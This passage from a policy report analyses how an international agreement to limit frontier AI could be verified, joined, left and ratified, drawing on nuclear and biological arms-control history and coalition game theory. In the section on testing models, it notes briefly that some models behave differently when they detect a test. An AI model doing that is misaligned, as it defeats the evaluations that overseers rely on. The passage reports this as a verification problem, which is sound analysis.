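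There is fairly good historical evidence that states resist inspections that could expose their vulnerabilities. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships, which took years to build in open shipyards, but not aircraft or armies, which would have required inspections. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have shown how low its military stocks had fallen, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard". Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programs by 1996 but still obstructed inspectors at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the office in charge of his personal security. Inspectors had reason to search that office because it had also hidden the weapons programs, but Saddam had reason to protect its secrets because the United States was trying to overthrow him.

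Negotiators can sometimes reduce the trade-off between verifying compliance and protecting secrets. In the early 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then concluded that it could not itself accept Soviet inspectors on those terms. The treaty that the two governments signed in 1987 provided for narrower inspections. At one missile factory, for example, a sensor would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of other missiles.

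### The Partial Test Ban Treaty, 1963

The Soviet Union first proposed a ban on nuclear tests in 1955, as part of a disarmament plan that would also have closed all foreign military bases. President Eisenhower endorsed a ban in 1957 but insisted on international inspections. In the summer of 1958, an international conference of experts concluded that a network of monitoring stations could verify a complete ban, with inspections where needed. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing that autumn and began to negotiate.

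Talks on a nuclear test ban stalled over verification, according to *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50* (Kimball and Boese, 2003). The Soviet Union wanted to agree on a treaty first and work out the checks afterward. The United States wanted the checks in the treaty, and American generals and weapons scientists feared that the Soviets would cheat. Robert McNamara, Kennedy's defense secretary, recalled a warning that the Soviets might test bombs behind the moon.

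Underground tests were the main difficulty in verifying a nuclear test ban. An explosion in the open air spreads radioactive debris that other countries can collect, but an underground explosion may produce only a tremor that looks like a small earthquake. Inspectors might then have to visit the site to tell the difference. In 1962, Soviet and American scientists proposed automatic recording stations, or "black boxes". Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, replied that these would not replace inspections because too little was known about Soviet earthquakes, according to the U.S. State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII*.

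The governments therefore argued about how many visits to allow each year. In August 1960 the Soviet Union offered three in response to an American proposal of 20, according to Time's *World Test Ban Chronology*. It withdrew the offer in November 1961, complaining of "NATO spies". In December 1962 Premier Nikita Khrushchev wrote to Kennedy that he would accept two to four visits, which he believed the United States had offered. He was relying on two informal conversations, held without an interpreter, between the American negotiator Arthur Dean and a Soviet deputy foreign minister. Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten. The United States lowered its demand to seven in February 1963, but the Soviet Union would not accept more than three.

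The gap between three and seven visits could block a treaty because it affected the chance of finding a secret test. Suppose instruments left 100 tremors a year unexplained, ten of them secret tests, and inspectors chose among them at random. Three visits would have a 27 percent chance of reaching at least one test site, seven would have 53 percent and twenty would have 90 percent. Real inspectors would have chosen better than at random, but their chances would still have depended on the number of visits.

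When the American envoy Averell Harriman arrived in Moscow in July 1963, Khrushchev refused to allow even one inspection visit because he saw every visit as an opportunity to spy. He compared American assurances to a cat promising to eat only the mice in a room and leave the bacon. He had reason to worry, since the United States had sent a spy plane over Russia in 1960 and had far more long-range missiles than the Soviet Union.

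In September 1961, Kennedy and the British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, proposed banning only tests in the atmosphere, which would require no inspections. Khrushchev, who had just resumed testing, refused. In August 1962, Kennedy and Macmillan offered a draft that also covered outer space and underwater tests. Two months later the Cuban missile crisis frightened the American and Soviet governments, and on 2 July 1963 Khrushchev said he would accept a ban in all three environments.

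The Moscow talks began on 15 July and ended ten days later. The United States gave up a clause permitting peaceful explosions in exchange for a right to withdraw. The Soviet Union stopped insisting on a non-aggression pact as a condition. According to Atomic Archive's *Limited Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, underground tests remained legal unless they spread radioactive debris beyond the testing country's borders. Other countries could also detect such debris.

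The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19 in September, and it took effect on 10 October. Kennedy had won the support of the Joint Chiefs of Staff by promising them an aggressive program of underground tests. The treaty greatly reduced radioactive fallout, though France and China did not join and kept testing in the atmosphere, France until 1974 and China until 1980. Underground testing continued for three decades. Kimball and Boese think the treaty also weakened public pressure for a complete ban, because it removed the most visible part of the arms race.

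Coe and Vaynman do not discuss the test ban, but it fits their argument well. The two governments could not agree on how to inspect underground tests, so they banned the tests they could detect from outside. Verification does not fully explain the treaty, because much the same offer had failed in 1961. The main changes after that were in the governments' fear of war and the public's fear of fallout. It also helped that both militaries could keep testing.

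### The Biological Weapons Convention, 1972

Governments took the opposite approach to biological weapons, banning their development, production and stockpiling without providing for inspectors. President Nixon had already ended the American offensive program in 1969. He signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975, according to *Legacy and impact of the 1925 Geneva Protocol*. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) explains that the convention relies on members to consult one another and volunteer information.

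The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and secretly expanded its weapons program, much of it through Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization. The Federation of American Scientists cites one estimate of more than 40,000 workers at 47 or more laboratories and test sites. In April 1979, anthrax escaped from a military facility in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. According to *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat and refused to let independent scientists investigate, and Boris Yeltsin admitted the accident only thirteen years later.

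Western governments suspected that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention but had no way to settle the matter. In 1989, fourteen years after the convention took effect, Vladimir Pasechnik, who had worked at Biopreparat, defected to Britain. He described a Soviet program ten times larger than American and British intelligence had estimated. *Nuclear blindness* reports that the United States and Britain were still openly challenging Russia about the program in 1993, after the Soviet Union had collapsed.

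Members of the Biological Weapons Convention tried to add verification later. Talks on a binding protocol began in 1995 and collapsed in 2001 after the United States rejected the chairman's draft (Whitehair and Brugger, *BWC Protocol Talks in Geneva Collapse Following U.S. Rejection*, 2001). More than 50 of the roughly 55 governments taking part had been willing to work from that draft.

The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, gave his reasons in a speech published in International Information Programs' *U.S. Says Biological Weapons Protocol Would Not Achieve its Objectives* (2001). He said the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant facilities, and the list kept changing. The ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of recognizable factories, but almost any sizable biology laboratory could work on biological weapons, so inspectors could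 visit only a small and rather arbitrary sample. They would be unlikely to find a secret program, but they might expose company secrets or weaknesses in American defenses against biological attack.

Mahley claimed that even the most intrusive inspections physically possible would not provide "useful, accurate, or complete information". Deterrence requires less than that, since a moderate chance of getting caught may be enough. He also spoke for the government with the largest biodefense program in the talks, and so the most to hide. But his point about the number of sites is hard to answer. The protocol might have failed even without him, because some governments wanted it to abolish export controls, which the United States would not accept.

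Verification returned to the agenda in 2022, when members set up a working group to strengthen the convention. By August 2026 the delegates had agreed on most of their draft report, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026), but on verification, more than fifty years after the convention was signed, the text still mainly lists what further talks might cover. The group's last scheduled session is on 7–11 December. The treaty came first and the checks were left for later, which is the order the Soviet Union had wanted for the test ban.

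A negotiator who wants to limit something that outsiders cannot see can narrow the promise to the part they can check, as the 1963 test ban treaty did. Otherwise, the government has to plan as if the other side might be breaking the promise. The United States was right to keep its biological defenses after the 1972 Biological Weapons Convention. An unverified promise can still be worth having if a breach would do little harm or if few states want to break it. The Shenzhen understanding on major military operations is unverified, because no satellite can show whether an officer or a machine approved a strike.

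### Five ways to check limits on AI

*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) gives the most detailed recent list of verification methods. It describes 28, intended mainly for the halt that Scher and his colleagues have proposed. Although Scher has strong reason to want verification to work, he is unsure how easy it would be.

| Method | What it can show | Readiness in late 2026 | What the other side may learn |
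|---|---|---|---|
| Counting chips | How much computing power a state has, and where | Partly ready; new chips are easier to track than old ones | Total capacity and the location of data centers |
| Inspecting data centers | Whether the declared machines are there and who controls them | Feasible with physical access, but no agreed procedure exists | Layout, security, customers, perhaps military work |
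| Records of chip use | Whether chips trained a new model or ran an existing one | Needs considerable research | Training methods and customers' data, unless software screens them out |
| Testing models | Whether a model is more capable than the rules should allow | In use, but cannot prove compliance | The model's strengths and weaknesses |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Whether a secret project exists | Ready | Anything the person knows |

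Scher considers whistleblowers and interviews straightforward to set up and thinks chip-use verification needs significant research. The other ratings are rougher judgments.

**Counting chips.** Few companies make advanced chips, so governments could track new ones from the factory. To find those already sold, they would need sales records, mandatory reports, data on electricity use and intelligence work. Scher and colleagues would require any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a monitored facility. Counting is the least revealing of these methods for commercial data centers, many of which are already public knowledge, but it would be much more sensitive for military ones. A count also cannot show what the chips are doing.

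**Inspecting data centers.** The American nuclear regulator has kept full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant in the country since 1978, which shows that a government can permanently inspect an industry within its own borders. International inspection has a weaker record. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may demand an inspection of any facility in another member state at short notice, and that state may not refuse, but Scher notes that no member has ever used this right. Governments would accept data center inspections more easily if they kept military computing in separate buildings, because visits to commercial sites would then reveal less.

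Software might use records of chips' power and memory use to tell whether they were training a model or answering users' questions, since the two make different demands on chips. The parties would also need proof that the records were complete and unaltered. The software could be designed, like the missile sensor of the 1980s, to report only whether the work was permitted. But the government checking compliance would have to trust the software to catch violations, and the government being checked would have to trust it not to leak secrets.

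Coe and Vaynman suggest that a neutral third party could monitor compliance. They also point out that a state might refuse for fear of spying, since the CIA reportedly placed people in the United Nations inspection teams in Iraq.

American and British government institutes already test Chinese open-weight models without China's help. If an agreement limited both computing power and research, an unexplained jump in ability would be a warning of a possible breach. But inspectors can test only the models they can obtain, and some models behave differently when they detect a test. Researchers also cannot predict very well how capable a model should be from what went into it, so a surprising result would be a reason to investigate rather than proof of a breach.

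**Interviews and whistleblowers.** Pasechnik's defection shows that one insider can reveal a great deal, but a government may have to wait a long time for one. Scher suggests secure channels, asylum for informants and their families, and large rewards. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. Rewards would probably work less well in China, where informants would face greater danger.

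Coe and Vaynman expect open societies to be easier to monitor from outside, so Washington would probably need more inspections of China than Beijing would need of the United States. For the same reason, the United States pressed for inspections during the Cold War and the more secretive Soviet Union resisted them. But American developers have more valuable technical secrets than Chinese developers, and an inspector who took home their training methods would help China catch up and so shorten Washington's response window.

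### Why research is harder to check

A frontier training run uses thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity, but developing a better training method may take very little of either. Scher cites a 2025 study by his colleague Peter Barnett, who found that developers had needed the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s for about half of the innovations used in two leading models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every group of chips that small, and the proposed halt would allow groups of up to 16 chips outside monitored facilities.

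Research is also harder to define than training. Governments can set a training limit as a number of operations, but for research they would have to judge whether a particular experiment was likely to improve frontier models. Changes to training data, which can make a model more capable, are especially hard to classify. Requiring developers to submit their plans in advance would help prevent accidental violations, but a government running a secret laboratory would not submit its plans.

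Inspectors might discover an undeclared method by reviewing the code for training runs on monitored clusters. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and several of the most important innovations have different effects at different scales, so someone developing a banned method in a small laboratory would want to try it on a large cluster. Scher considers this code review one of the most valuable checks, though it can't catch a state that has a large secret data center where it could test the method.

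The number of people to watch is also limited. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier development. He guesses that if their work became illegal, total effort would fall to between 1 and 10 percent of its earlier level. He calls this speculative, and it would depend on governments enforcing the law against their own laboratories, which a government that had secretly ordered the research would not do.

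AI systems may soon do most of this research. Governments could monitor those systems more closely than they could monitor people, with fewer legal objections. But a copy of a model is easier to hide than a scientist, and governments can't interview it informally or offer it asylum. Once a secret project no longer needs many people, inspectors lose the informants they would otherwise rely on most. Scher therefore regards secret data centers as the hardest problem.

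### If AI needs less computing power

Sixteen H100s, running at 40 percent of their top speed for 16-bit work, would need about five years to perform 10²⁴ operations, the training ceiling in the proposed halt. If better training methods halved the computation needed for a given capability every year, then after four years the same 16 chips could train an equally capable model in just under four months, still outside any monitored facility.

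The governments could respond by lowering the limits. To offset four years of halving, they would have to reduce the permitted group from 16 chips to one. The rules would then apply to many universities and small companies, and inspectors would have far more sites to visit, most of them holding unrelated secrets. Checking AI training would become more like checking biology laboratories, where the protocol failed in 2001 because there were too many sites.

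If AI development came to need fewer chips, this would probably weaken limits on training more than limits on research, since much research already uses too few chips to detect. But it would also weaken the best check on research, because someone with a new method would have less need to test it on a large monitored cluster.

A ceiling on training computation becomes less effective if research continues freely, because research reduces the computation that developers need. Limiting research as well would make the ceiling last longer, but only if governments complied with the research limits, which are the hardest part of the agreement to check. Negotiators who doubt that governments would comply could cap training alone for a short period, and review the ceiling before small groups of chips can do the work of large ones.

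## Bringing in other states and setting the terms of exit

A training ceiling that the United States and China could verify in each other's data centers would not bind developers in France, South Korea or the Gulf. Those states would benefit from the two rivals' restraint whether or not they joined, so each has a reason to stay out while others limit their training. Economists call this free-riding, which differs from cheating because a state that never signs has not broken an agreement.

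### Why the fourth state stays out

An agreement is self-enforcing if, without a higher authority to compel them, no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett, 1998) works out how large such an agreement can be. VoxEU's *Global environmental problems need regional solutions* adds a condition from Barrett's work, that members must do better together than with no cooperation.

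In an example with ten identical states, a state that holds back gives up 2.5 units and gives each of the ten, itself included, a benefit of 1. A state acting alone would give up 2.5 to gain 1, so it races. If all ten held back, each would have a net gain of 10 − 2.5 = 7.5.

If only two states signed an agreement, each would get 2 − 2.5 = −0.5 from holding back, so they wouldn't do it. If three signed, each would get 3 − 2.5 = 0.5, which is better than nothing, so they would hold back. The other seven would get 3 each without holding back.

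If one of the three states left, the other two would lose by continuing, so they would stop. The state that left would then get 0 instead of 0.5, so no state leaves. A fourth state would get 4 − 2.5 = 1.5 by joining, but it gets 3 by staying out. The group therefore stays at three members, the smallest whole number above the cost divided by the benefit.

The same rule gives larger groups when holding back costs more:

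| Cost of holding back | Stable group | Total gain if all ten held back | Total gain from the stable group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 3 | 75 | 22.5 |
| 5.5 | 6 | 45 | 27 |
| 8.5 | 9 | 15 | 13.5 |
| 9.5 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

At a cost of 8.5, the agreement is worthwhile only if it has nine members, so it collapses if any of them leaves. This keeps the members in, but they gain little from cooperating. Barrett concludes that more states cooperate when there is less need for it.

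Barrett gets the same group of three if he assumes that every member always keeps its word. Making members more honest would not enlarge the group, because the seven outsiders have promised nothing. He also argues that a threat strong enough to stop members from leaving will stop them from cheating, since the worst a cheater can do is act as if it had left. But in his model, every state can see what the others do, so his argument doesn't remove the need for verification.

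### Paying states to join

The fourth state and every later one lose 1.5 by joining, because each gives up 2.5 and adds only 1 to its own benefit. A reward of at least 1.5, given only to members, would bring in all ten states. With a reward of exactly 1.5, the last state gets 9 whether it stays out or joins (7.5 + 1.5). Barrett assumes that a state joins if it is no worse off, though a careful negotiator would offer a little more.

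Payments from the founders would not sustain a four-state agreement. Each founder gains 1 when the fourth state joins, so the three could each pay the newcomer 0.5 and still be better off, ending up with 1 each. But a founder that then left would get 3, since the other three could continue the agreement without payments. The members need a reward that costs them little to supply and that founders would also lose by leaving. Access to chips might qualify, since the seller profits from each sale.

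A penalty of 1.5 on outsiders would change their choice in the same way. The trade limits in the Montreal Protocol worked roughly like this. Barrett counts a threat as credible only if the states that must carry it out would be better off doing so than not. A chip exporter loses sales when it cuts off a customer, so outsiders may doubt that it will.

### When some states matter more than others

Real states differ enormously. Suppose that, of ten states, two leaders each lose 5 by holding back, and each leader's restraint benefits every state by 4. The other eight each lose 1, and each one's restraint benefits every state by only 0.25. If only the two leaders hold back, each leader gains a net 3 and each minor state gains 8, for a total of 70. If only the eight minor states hold back, the total is 12, so an agreement among them would achieve about a sixth as much as one between the two leaders.

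*Asymmetries in international environmental agreements* (Pavlova and de Zeeuw, 2013) finds that, without payments, large groups can be stable only if they include countries that contribute little, and that a small group of countries whose contributions matter is always better.

Payments can work when the payers are indispensable. If one of the minor states built large data centers, it might lose 2.5 by restraining itself, while its restraint would benefit every state, including itself, by 1. It would therefore lose 1.5 by joining. The two leaders would gain 1 each, so they could each pay it 0.75 and still benefit. Neither leader would then gain by leaving, because the other would start racing again. By contrast, among ten identical states, no founder was indispensable in a group of four.

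*The Anti-paradox of Cooperation* (Finus and McGinty, 2015) shows that, with well-designed payments, full membership is stable under many unequal distributions of costs and benefits, sometimes with very large gains. Full membership can even be stable without payments if the states that benefit most also have the lowest costs. That condition seems unlikely to hold for AI, since the United States and China would probably have both the most to gain from ending their race and the most to give up. The paper also models shared benefits such as clean air, and leaves out rivalry between members.

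### The Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968

Five states had tested nuclear weapons by the end of 1964, and President Kennedy had warned the year before that 15 to 25 states might have them in the 1970s. The United States and the Soviet Union both wanted to prevent this. For several years they could not agree on a treaty text, because the United States was considering a shared NATO nuclear force that would have included West Germany, an idea it dropped in 1966. In August 1967 the two governments submitted identical drafts that left the article on inspections blank, and they did not fill it in until January 1968.

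Other governments then bargained over the terms. States without nuclear weapons had to promise never to acquire them and to accept inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency. In return, the treaty recognized their right to civilian nuclear technology and promised them help with it. The nuclear states agreed to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race and on disarmament. The first American and Soviet drafts had no time limit, but Italy and others objected, and the final treaty was set to last 25 years, after which the members would decide whether to extend it.

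The non-nuclear states did not get a timetable for disarmament or a binding promise of protection. Many of them probably valued their neighbors' promises more than anything the superpowers offered.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty needed ratification by the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and any 40 other states. It took effect in March 1970, less than two years after it opened for signature. West Germany and Japan ratified it later in the decade, and France and China, which already had nuclear weapons, joined in 1992. In 1995 the members made it permanent.

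India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. India objected that the treaty let five countries keep their nuclear weapons while barring everyone else from having them. After India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, the main exporters of nuclear technology began to coordinate restrictions on what they sold. Nine states have nuclear weapons today, far fewer than Kennedy feared. American and Soviet pressure on their own allies, as well as the treaty, helped keep the number down.

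A member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty may withdraw with three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have put its supreme interests at risk. Only North Korea has used this clause. It joined in 1985 and gave notice in March 1993, after inspectors asked to see two suspicious sites. It suspended the withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect, and in 1994 the United States promised it fuel oil and two reactors in exchange for a freeze on its plutonium program. That deal broke down in 2002. In January 2003 North Korea revived its 1993 notice, claimed that only one day of the notice period remained, and left. It tested a bomb in 2006. Many members do not recognize the withdrawal, and Finke notes that the United States still treats North Korea as a member in violation.

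### The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, 1996

The 1995 conference also called for a complete ban on nuclear tests by the following year. Negotiators in Geneva had a draft by the summer of 1996, but India was able to block it because the forum worked by consensus. Australia took the text to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it in September by 158 votes to 3. President Clinton signed it, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*.

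The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty has still not taken effect. Peace and Health Blog's *30 years later the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)* (2026) explains that the treaty enters into force 180 days after all 44 states on a list have ratified it. These states had all taken part in the talks and had nuclear power or research reactors. Britain, China and Russia did not want to give up testing while India, Pakistan and Israel stayed free to test. India had already said it would not sign, so the negotiators knew this requirement might keep the treaty from taking effect.

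By July 2026, 179 states had ratified the treaty, according to CTBTO (2026), the organization preparing for its entry into force. Nine of the 44 states whose ratification is required had not: China, Egypt, India, Iran, Israel, North Korea, Pakistan, Russia and the United States. Russia had ratified in 2000 but withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the American position. Governments have met regularly to speed up the treaty's entry into force, but they cannot vote to shorten the list of required states. They met for the fourteenth time in September 2025 (Bjertén, 2025, *The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty languishes amidst geopolitical standoffs*). In the declaration from that meeting, published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, they regretted "the absence for many years of any further progress" among the required states that had not ratified.

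Requiring every state on a long list to ratify is risky even when each one seems likely to do so. If each of 44 states independently had a 98 percent chance of ratifying, the chance that all would ratify would be 41 percent. At 95 percent each, it would be 10 percent. Some states also wait for others to go first, which makes matters worse. Pakistan, for example, is unlikely to ratify before India.

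The treaty has still had some effect. More than 90 percent of its 337 monitoring facilities are running, and they detected all of North Korea's declared tests. No other country has tested a nuclear weapon this century. But members cannot request an on-site inspection until the treaty is in force.

A lower threshold would have avoided the delay but would not have brought in the missing states. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons needed only 50 ratifications and has been in force since 2021. It had 75 members when its first review conference opened on 30 November, according to UA.News' *First conference to review nuclear weapons ban treaty opens at UN* (2026), but no state with nuclear weapons has signed it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty's entry-into-force rule worked better because it named only the three states whose ratification was essential.

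### A core of two or a wide conference

If a conference of many states wrote an AI treaty, middle powers would have a say in it, and the UN would have the central role Beijing wants for it. The conference would also need American participation, which Trump has refused for anything like global regulation. Any government could block the text if the conference worked by consensus, and a few could stop the treaty later if it instead required a long list of ratifications.

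Scher and colleagues would start with the United States and China. They expect the two to attract nearly all other states through their influence, and to suppress AI development in any that refuse. This seems optimistic, since India has stayed out of the Non-Proliferation Treaty for more than half a century. Finke assumes a larger group, China and the members of NATO. That would include Britain, France, Canada and the Netherlands from the start, but not South Korea, Japan, Taiwan or the Gulf states.

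The nuclear negotiators combined the two methods. The two superpowers settled the main prohibition, and other governments then changed the treaty's duration and benefits. The United States and China could likewise agree on a ceiling and how to check it, then negotiate the terms on rewards, review and exit with other states. Their task would be harder in one respect, because the superpowers kept their own weapons in 1968, while a halt to frontier training would bind the leaders more than anyone else. For the same reason, other states would have less cause to complain of unfairness.

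A ceiling could take effect as soon as the two leaders had ratified it, and either could suspend it if certain other states had not joined within, say, two years. That would protect the leaders from being undercut without letting any one of those states block the ceiling from taking effect.

| States that might stay out | What they could offer developers | What the core could use |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, France, Canada | Researchers and existing AI companies | Chips, cloud services, access to markets |
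| South Korea, Japan | Engineers, capital, parts of the chip industry | AI processors, American security guarantees |
| United Arab Emirates, Saudi Arabia | Money, energy and data centers | Chips and the staff to run them |
| India | Engineers and a large market | Chips and investment |
| Russia | Energy and a government used to sanctions | Chinese supplies, but few Western ones |

The core states would also need Taiwan and the Netherlands to join early, even if no frontier developer ever moved there, because Taiwanese and Dutch companies could equip anyone outside the agreement.

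Restraint by the core would make staying out more attractive, since some investors and researchers would move to states outside the agreement. In the example with ten identical states, suppose each member that held back also sent 0.5 worth of business to every outsider. A fourth state would then lose 3 by joining instead of 1.5, and the tenth would lose 6. The last states to join would demand the most, so the core should start by recruiting those best able to host a large training run.

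Chips are a stronger reward if both leaders are in the agreement, because a country that Nvidia refused to supply could not simply turn to Huawei. But a state could leave after receiving its chips and keep them. Rented computing power would be safer for the core to offer, since the supplier can cut it off at once. Scher and colleagues propose security guarantees, sanctions, export controls and visa bans, and would allow members to disrupt a dangerous project if necessary. Disrupting a nuclear power's project could start a war.

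### How comparable treaties end

A government also has to know how it could leave. Finke compared the exit terms of several treaties on weapons and the environment and found that none of the treaties defined when its purpose would be achieved and its restrictions could end. The exit terms mostly cover what happens when one state wants to leave.

| Treaty | Duration | Notice to leave | What has happened |
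|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then permanent | 3 months | North Korea gave notice in 1993 and left in 2003 |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months | The United States left in 2002 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | 3 months | Nobody has left |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first four years | Nobody has left |
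| New START, 2010 | 10 years, with an extension of up to five | 3 months | Russia suspended it in 2023; it expired in February 2026 |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first three years | The United States has given notice twice |

If an agreement has no exit terms, the general law of treaties normally requires a government to get the consent of all the other parties before it leaves, unless the parties meant to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies it. A fundamental change of circumstances can also be a ground for leaving, but the conditions are strict. Finke thinks a realistic chance of an outsider overtaking the members would probably meet them.

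That makes an open-ended AI agreement hard to accept. Consider a government that gains 2 units a year from a training ceiling while large models are dangerous, but would lose 3 units a year from it once they were safe. It sees an even chance that researchers will make them safe within five years, and no chance after that. A five-year agreement is worth 10 units to it. Under a permanent one, it would gain the same 10 units but then lose an average of half a unit a year, or 15 units over the next thirty years, so it would refuse. It might well sign the five-year agreement and renew it if the danger remained. Finke expects governments to change their minds about AI faster than about most subjects, and thinks that those without a legal way to leave the agreement are more likely to break it.

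### Five years and four months' notice

Ideally, an agreement would end, or its ceiling would rise, once AI development was safe enough. Finke calls a rule for raising the ceiling a relaxation condition. He gives most weight to whether a condition would track the real danger, followed by members' freedom to decide for themselves, ease of checking, and precedent. No condition he considers does well on all four.

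A fixed end date is easy to check, but developers could spend the last months preparing to race. A period without AI accidents would be a poor test because someone could stage an accident to keep the ceiling in place. A council of experts might judge the danger better, but governments could disagree with it and would dislike handing over the decision. Even a narrow technical test can mislead. Finke describes an AI system that testers attacked for about 3,000 hours without getting harmful answers to all ten test questions. When the developer opened a similar challenge to the public, several people managed it within five days.

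Finke therefore recommends a ceiling that takes effect at once and ends after five years. During that time, a new organization would propose conditions for relaxing it, covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. The members would have to approve these conditions, which is meant to prevent any that are too lax or too strict for some of them. If they could not agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or let it end. The idea comes from the 1985 ozone framework, but Finke would impose the restrictions immediately because AI changes much faster than the ozone layer did.

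A member could also leave early because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. Finke is thinking of an outsider that was well behind but has just acquired enough chips for a training run at the ceiling and is starting to build a data center. Members would need to be free of the agreement in time to stay ahead of it. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months. In a study of 86 international agreements that he cites, 28 percent had notice periods about the same or shorter. If no outsider could catch up, he would leave out the withdrawal clause.

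The reasoning assumes that members notice the construction when it starts. If they noticed two months later, they would still be waiting out the notice period when the building was finished, although the outsider would then have to train its model. A much shorter notice period would reduce this delay, but it would also give the other members less warning that a rival was about to resume.

Five years may be harder to defend than four months, since cooperation lasts only about 19 months in Gan's main example. In *Free-riding, Participation, Coalitions*, Harstad objects to fixing the term in advance for a different reason. In his model of climate agreements, if one country stays out, the others can sign only a short agreement and wait for that country to return. A short agreement discourages investment in clean technology, which also hurts the country that stayed out, so the prospect of a short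 agreement gives that country a reason to join. Harstad therefore recommends letting members choose the duration once they know who has joined. It is less clear what would correspond to clean technology in an AI agreement, though joint safety research might.

North Korea's exit suggests two additions to Finke's terms. The agreement should specify whether a state that suspends its withdrawal notice must later restart the four-month notice period. It should also specify, preferably before delivery, what happens to the chips and services a state receives for joining if it later leaves.

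## Approval at home and the effect of accidents

Good terms for joining and leaving don't help a government that cannot get the agreement approved at home. The range of terms it could get approved, which Putnam calls its win-set, depends on who has to approve the agreement, who else could block it and what each of them wants. Where the approvers vote, an analyst can estimate the result by counting likely votes.

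Suppose that 40 of the 100 US senators would accept any limit on training that also bound China, and another 20 would accept one only with inspections in China. Fifteen more would accept any limit that kept Chinese inspectors out of American data centers, and the last 25 would reject any treaty. A treaty without inspections would get 55 votes and one with mutual inspections would get 60, both short of the 67 needed. Monitoring without visiting inspectors might satisfy both the 20 who want inspections in China and the 15 who oppose Chinese inspectors, which would bring the total to 75. Asking senators only whether they favor a limit would not show that the outcome depends on how compliance is monitored.

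### Who has to approve in Washington

The Supreme Court has held that only the president can negotiate treaties, according to *International Law and Agreements* (Mulligan 2023). Congress can pass laws on AI, but it cannot open talks with China that President Trump does not want, and his term runs until January 2029. His opposition to outside limits is the first obstacle to the United States signing a multilateral agreement.

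If he or a successor signed a treaty, the Constitution would require the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, or 67 votes if all 100 attend. After the November elections, Democrats will hold 56 seats and Republicans 44, according to CBS News (2026). With full attendance, a treaty would need 11 Republican votes if every Democrat supported it, or 23 Democratic votes if every Republican did.

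Such majorities are possible but require major concessions. The Senate approved the New START nuclear treaty by 71 votes to 26 in 2010, with 13 Republicans in favor, after President Obama promised to spend heavily on modernizing nuclear weapons. It rejected the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty in 1999, with 48 votes in favor and 51 against.

Senators can also attach conditions to their consent. The president cannot ratify the treaty without accepting them, and the other parties must agree to any change to the text. A condition that wins over the last few senators may therefore lead China to reject the treaty.

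### The way round the Senate

Mulligan cites an estimate that more than 90 percent of American international agreements are executive agreements, which bind the country under international law without the two-thirds Senate vote that a treaty needs. Congress approves some of them by ordinary legislation, as it did with the North American Free Trade Agreement. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end debate (The Rio Times, *Democrats Win Senate by Flipping Seven Seats*, 2026), so 56 Democrats would need four Republicans instead of the 11 that a treaty would require.

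A president can make other executive agreements alone if the Constitution gives him authority over the subject. If his authority is unclear, a court may consider whether Congress approved or objected. He can also sign a non-binding commitment, which does not change American law.

| Route | Approval needed | Minimum Republican votes if all 56 Democrats agree | How it can end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | Two-thirds of senators present | 11, if all 100 vote | Presidents have withdrawn alone, but the law is disputed |
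| Executive agreement approved by Congress | Both houses, usually with 60 Senate votes to end debate | 4 | Congress can set the terms; otherwise presidents claim the power to withdraw |
| Executive agreement by the president alone | The president | None | Any later president can end it |
| Non-binding commitment | The president | None | Any later president can drop it |

Obama used the last route in 2015 to agree to limits on Iran's nuclear program, and Trump abandoned the deal in 2018. China would have to consider that an agreement Trump signed alone might last only until 2029.

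An agreement without a statute may also fail to bind the companies. Many international agreements need a law from Congress before American courts can enforce them. A president who promised China that inspectors could enter private data centers would probably need such a law to make an unwilling company admit them.

A treaty needs the Senate's approval, but that does not stop a later president from withdrawing. President George W. Bush left the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 without asking the Senate. Congress can slow a withdrawal by setting terms in a statute, as it did in 1948 when it authorized membership in the World Health Organization and provided for one year's notice before leaving. The first Trump administration gave a year's notice in 2020, which left time for President Biden to cancel the withdrawal. Trump gave notice again in 2025, and the United States left a year later.

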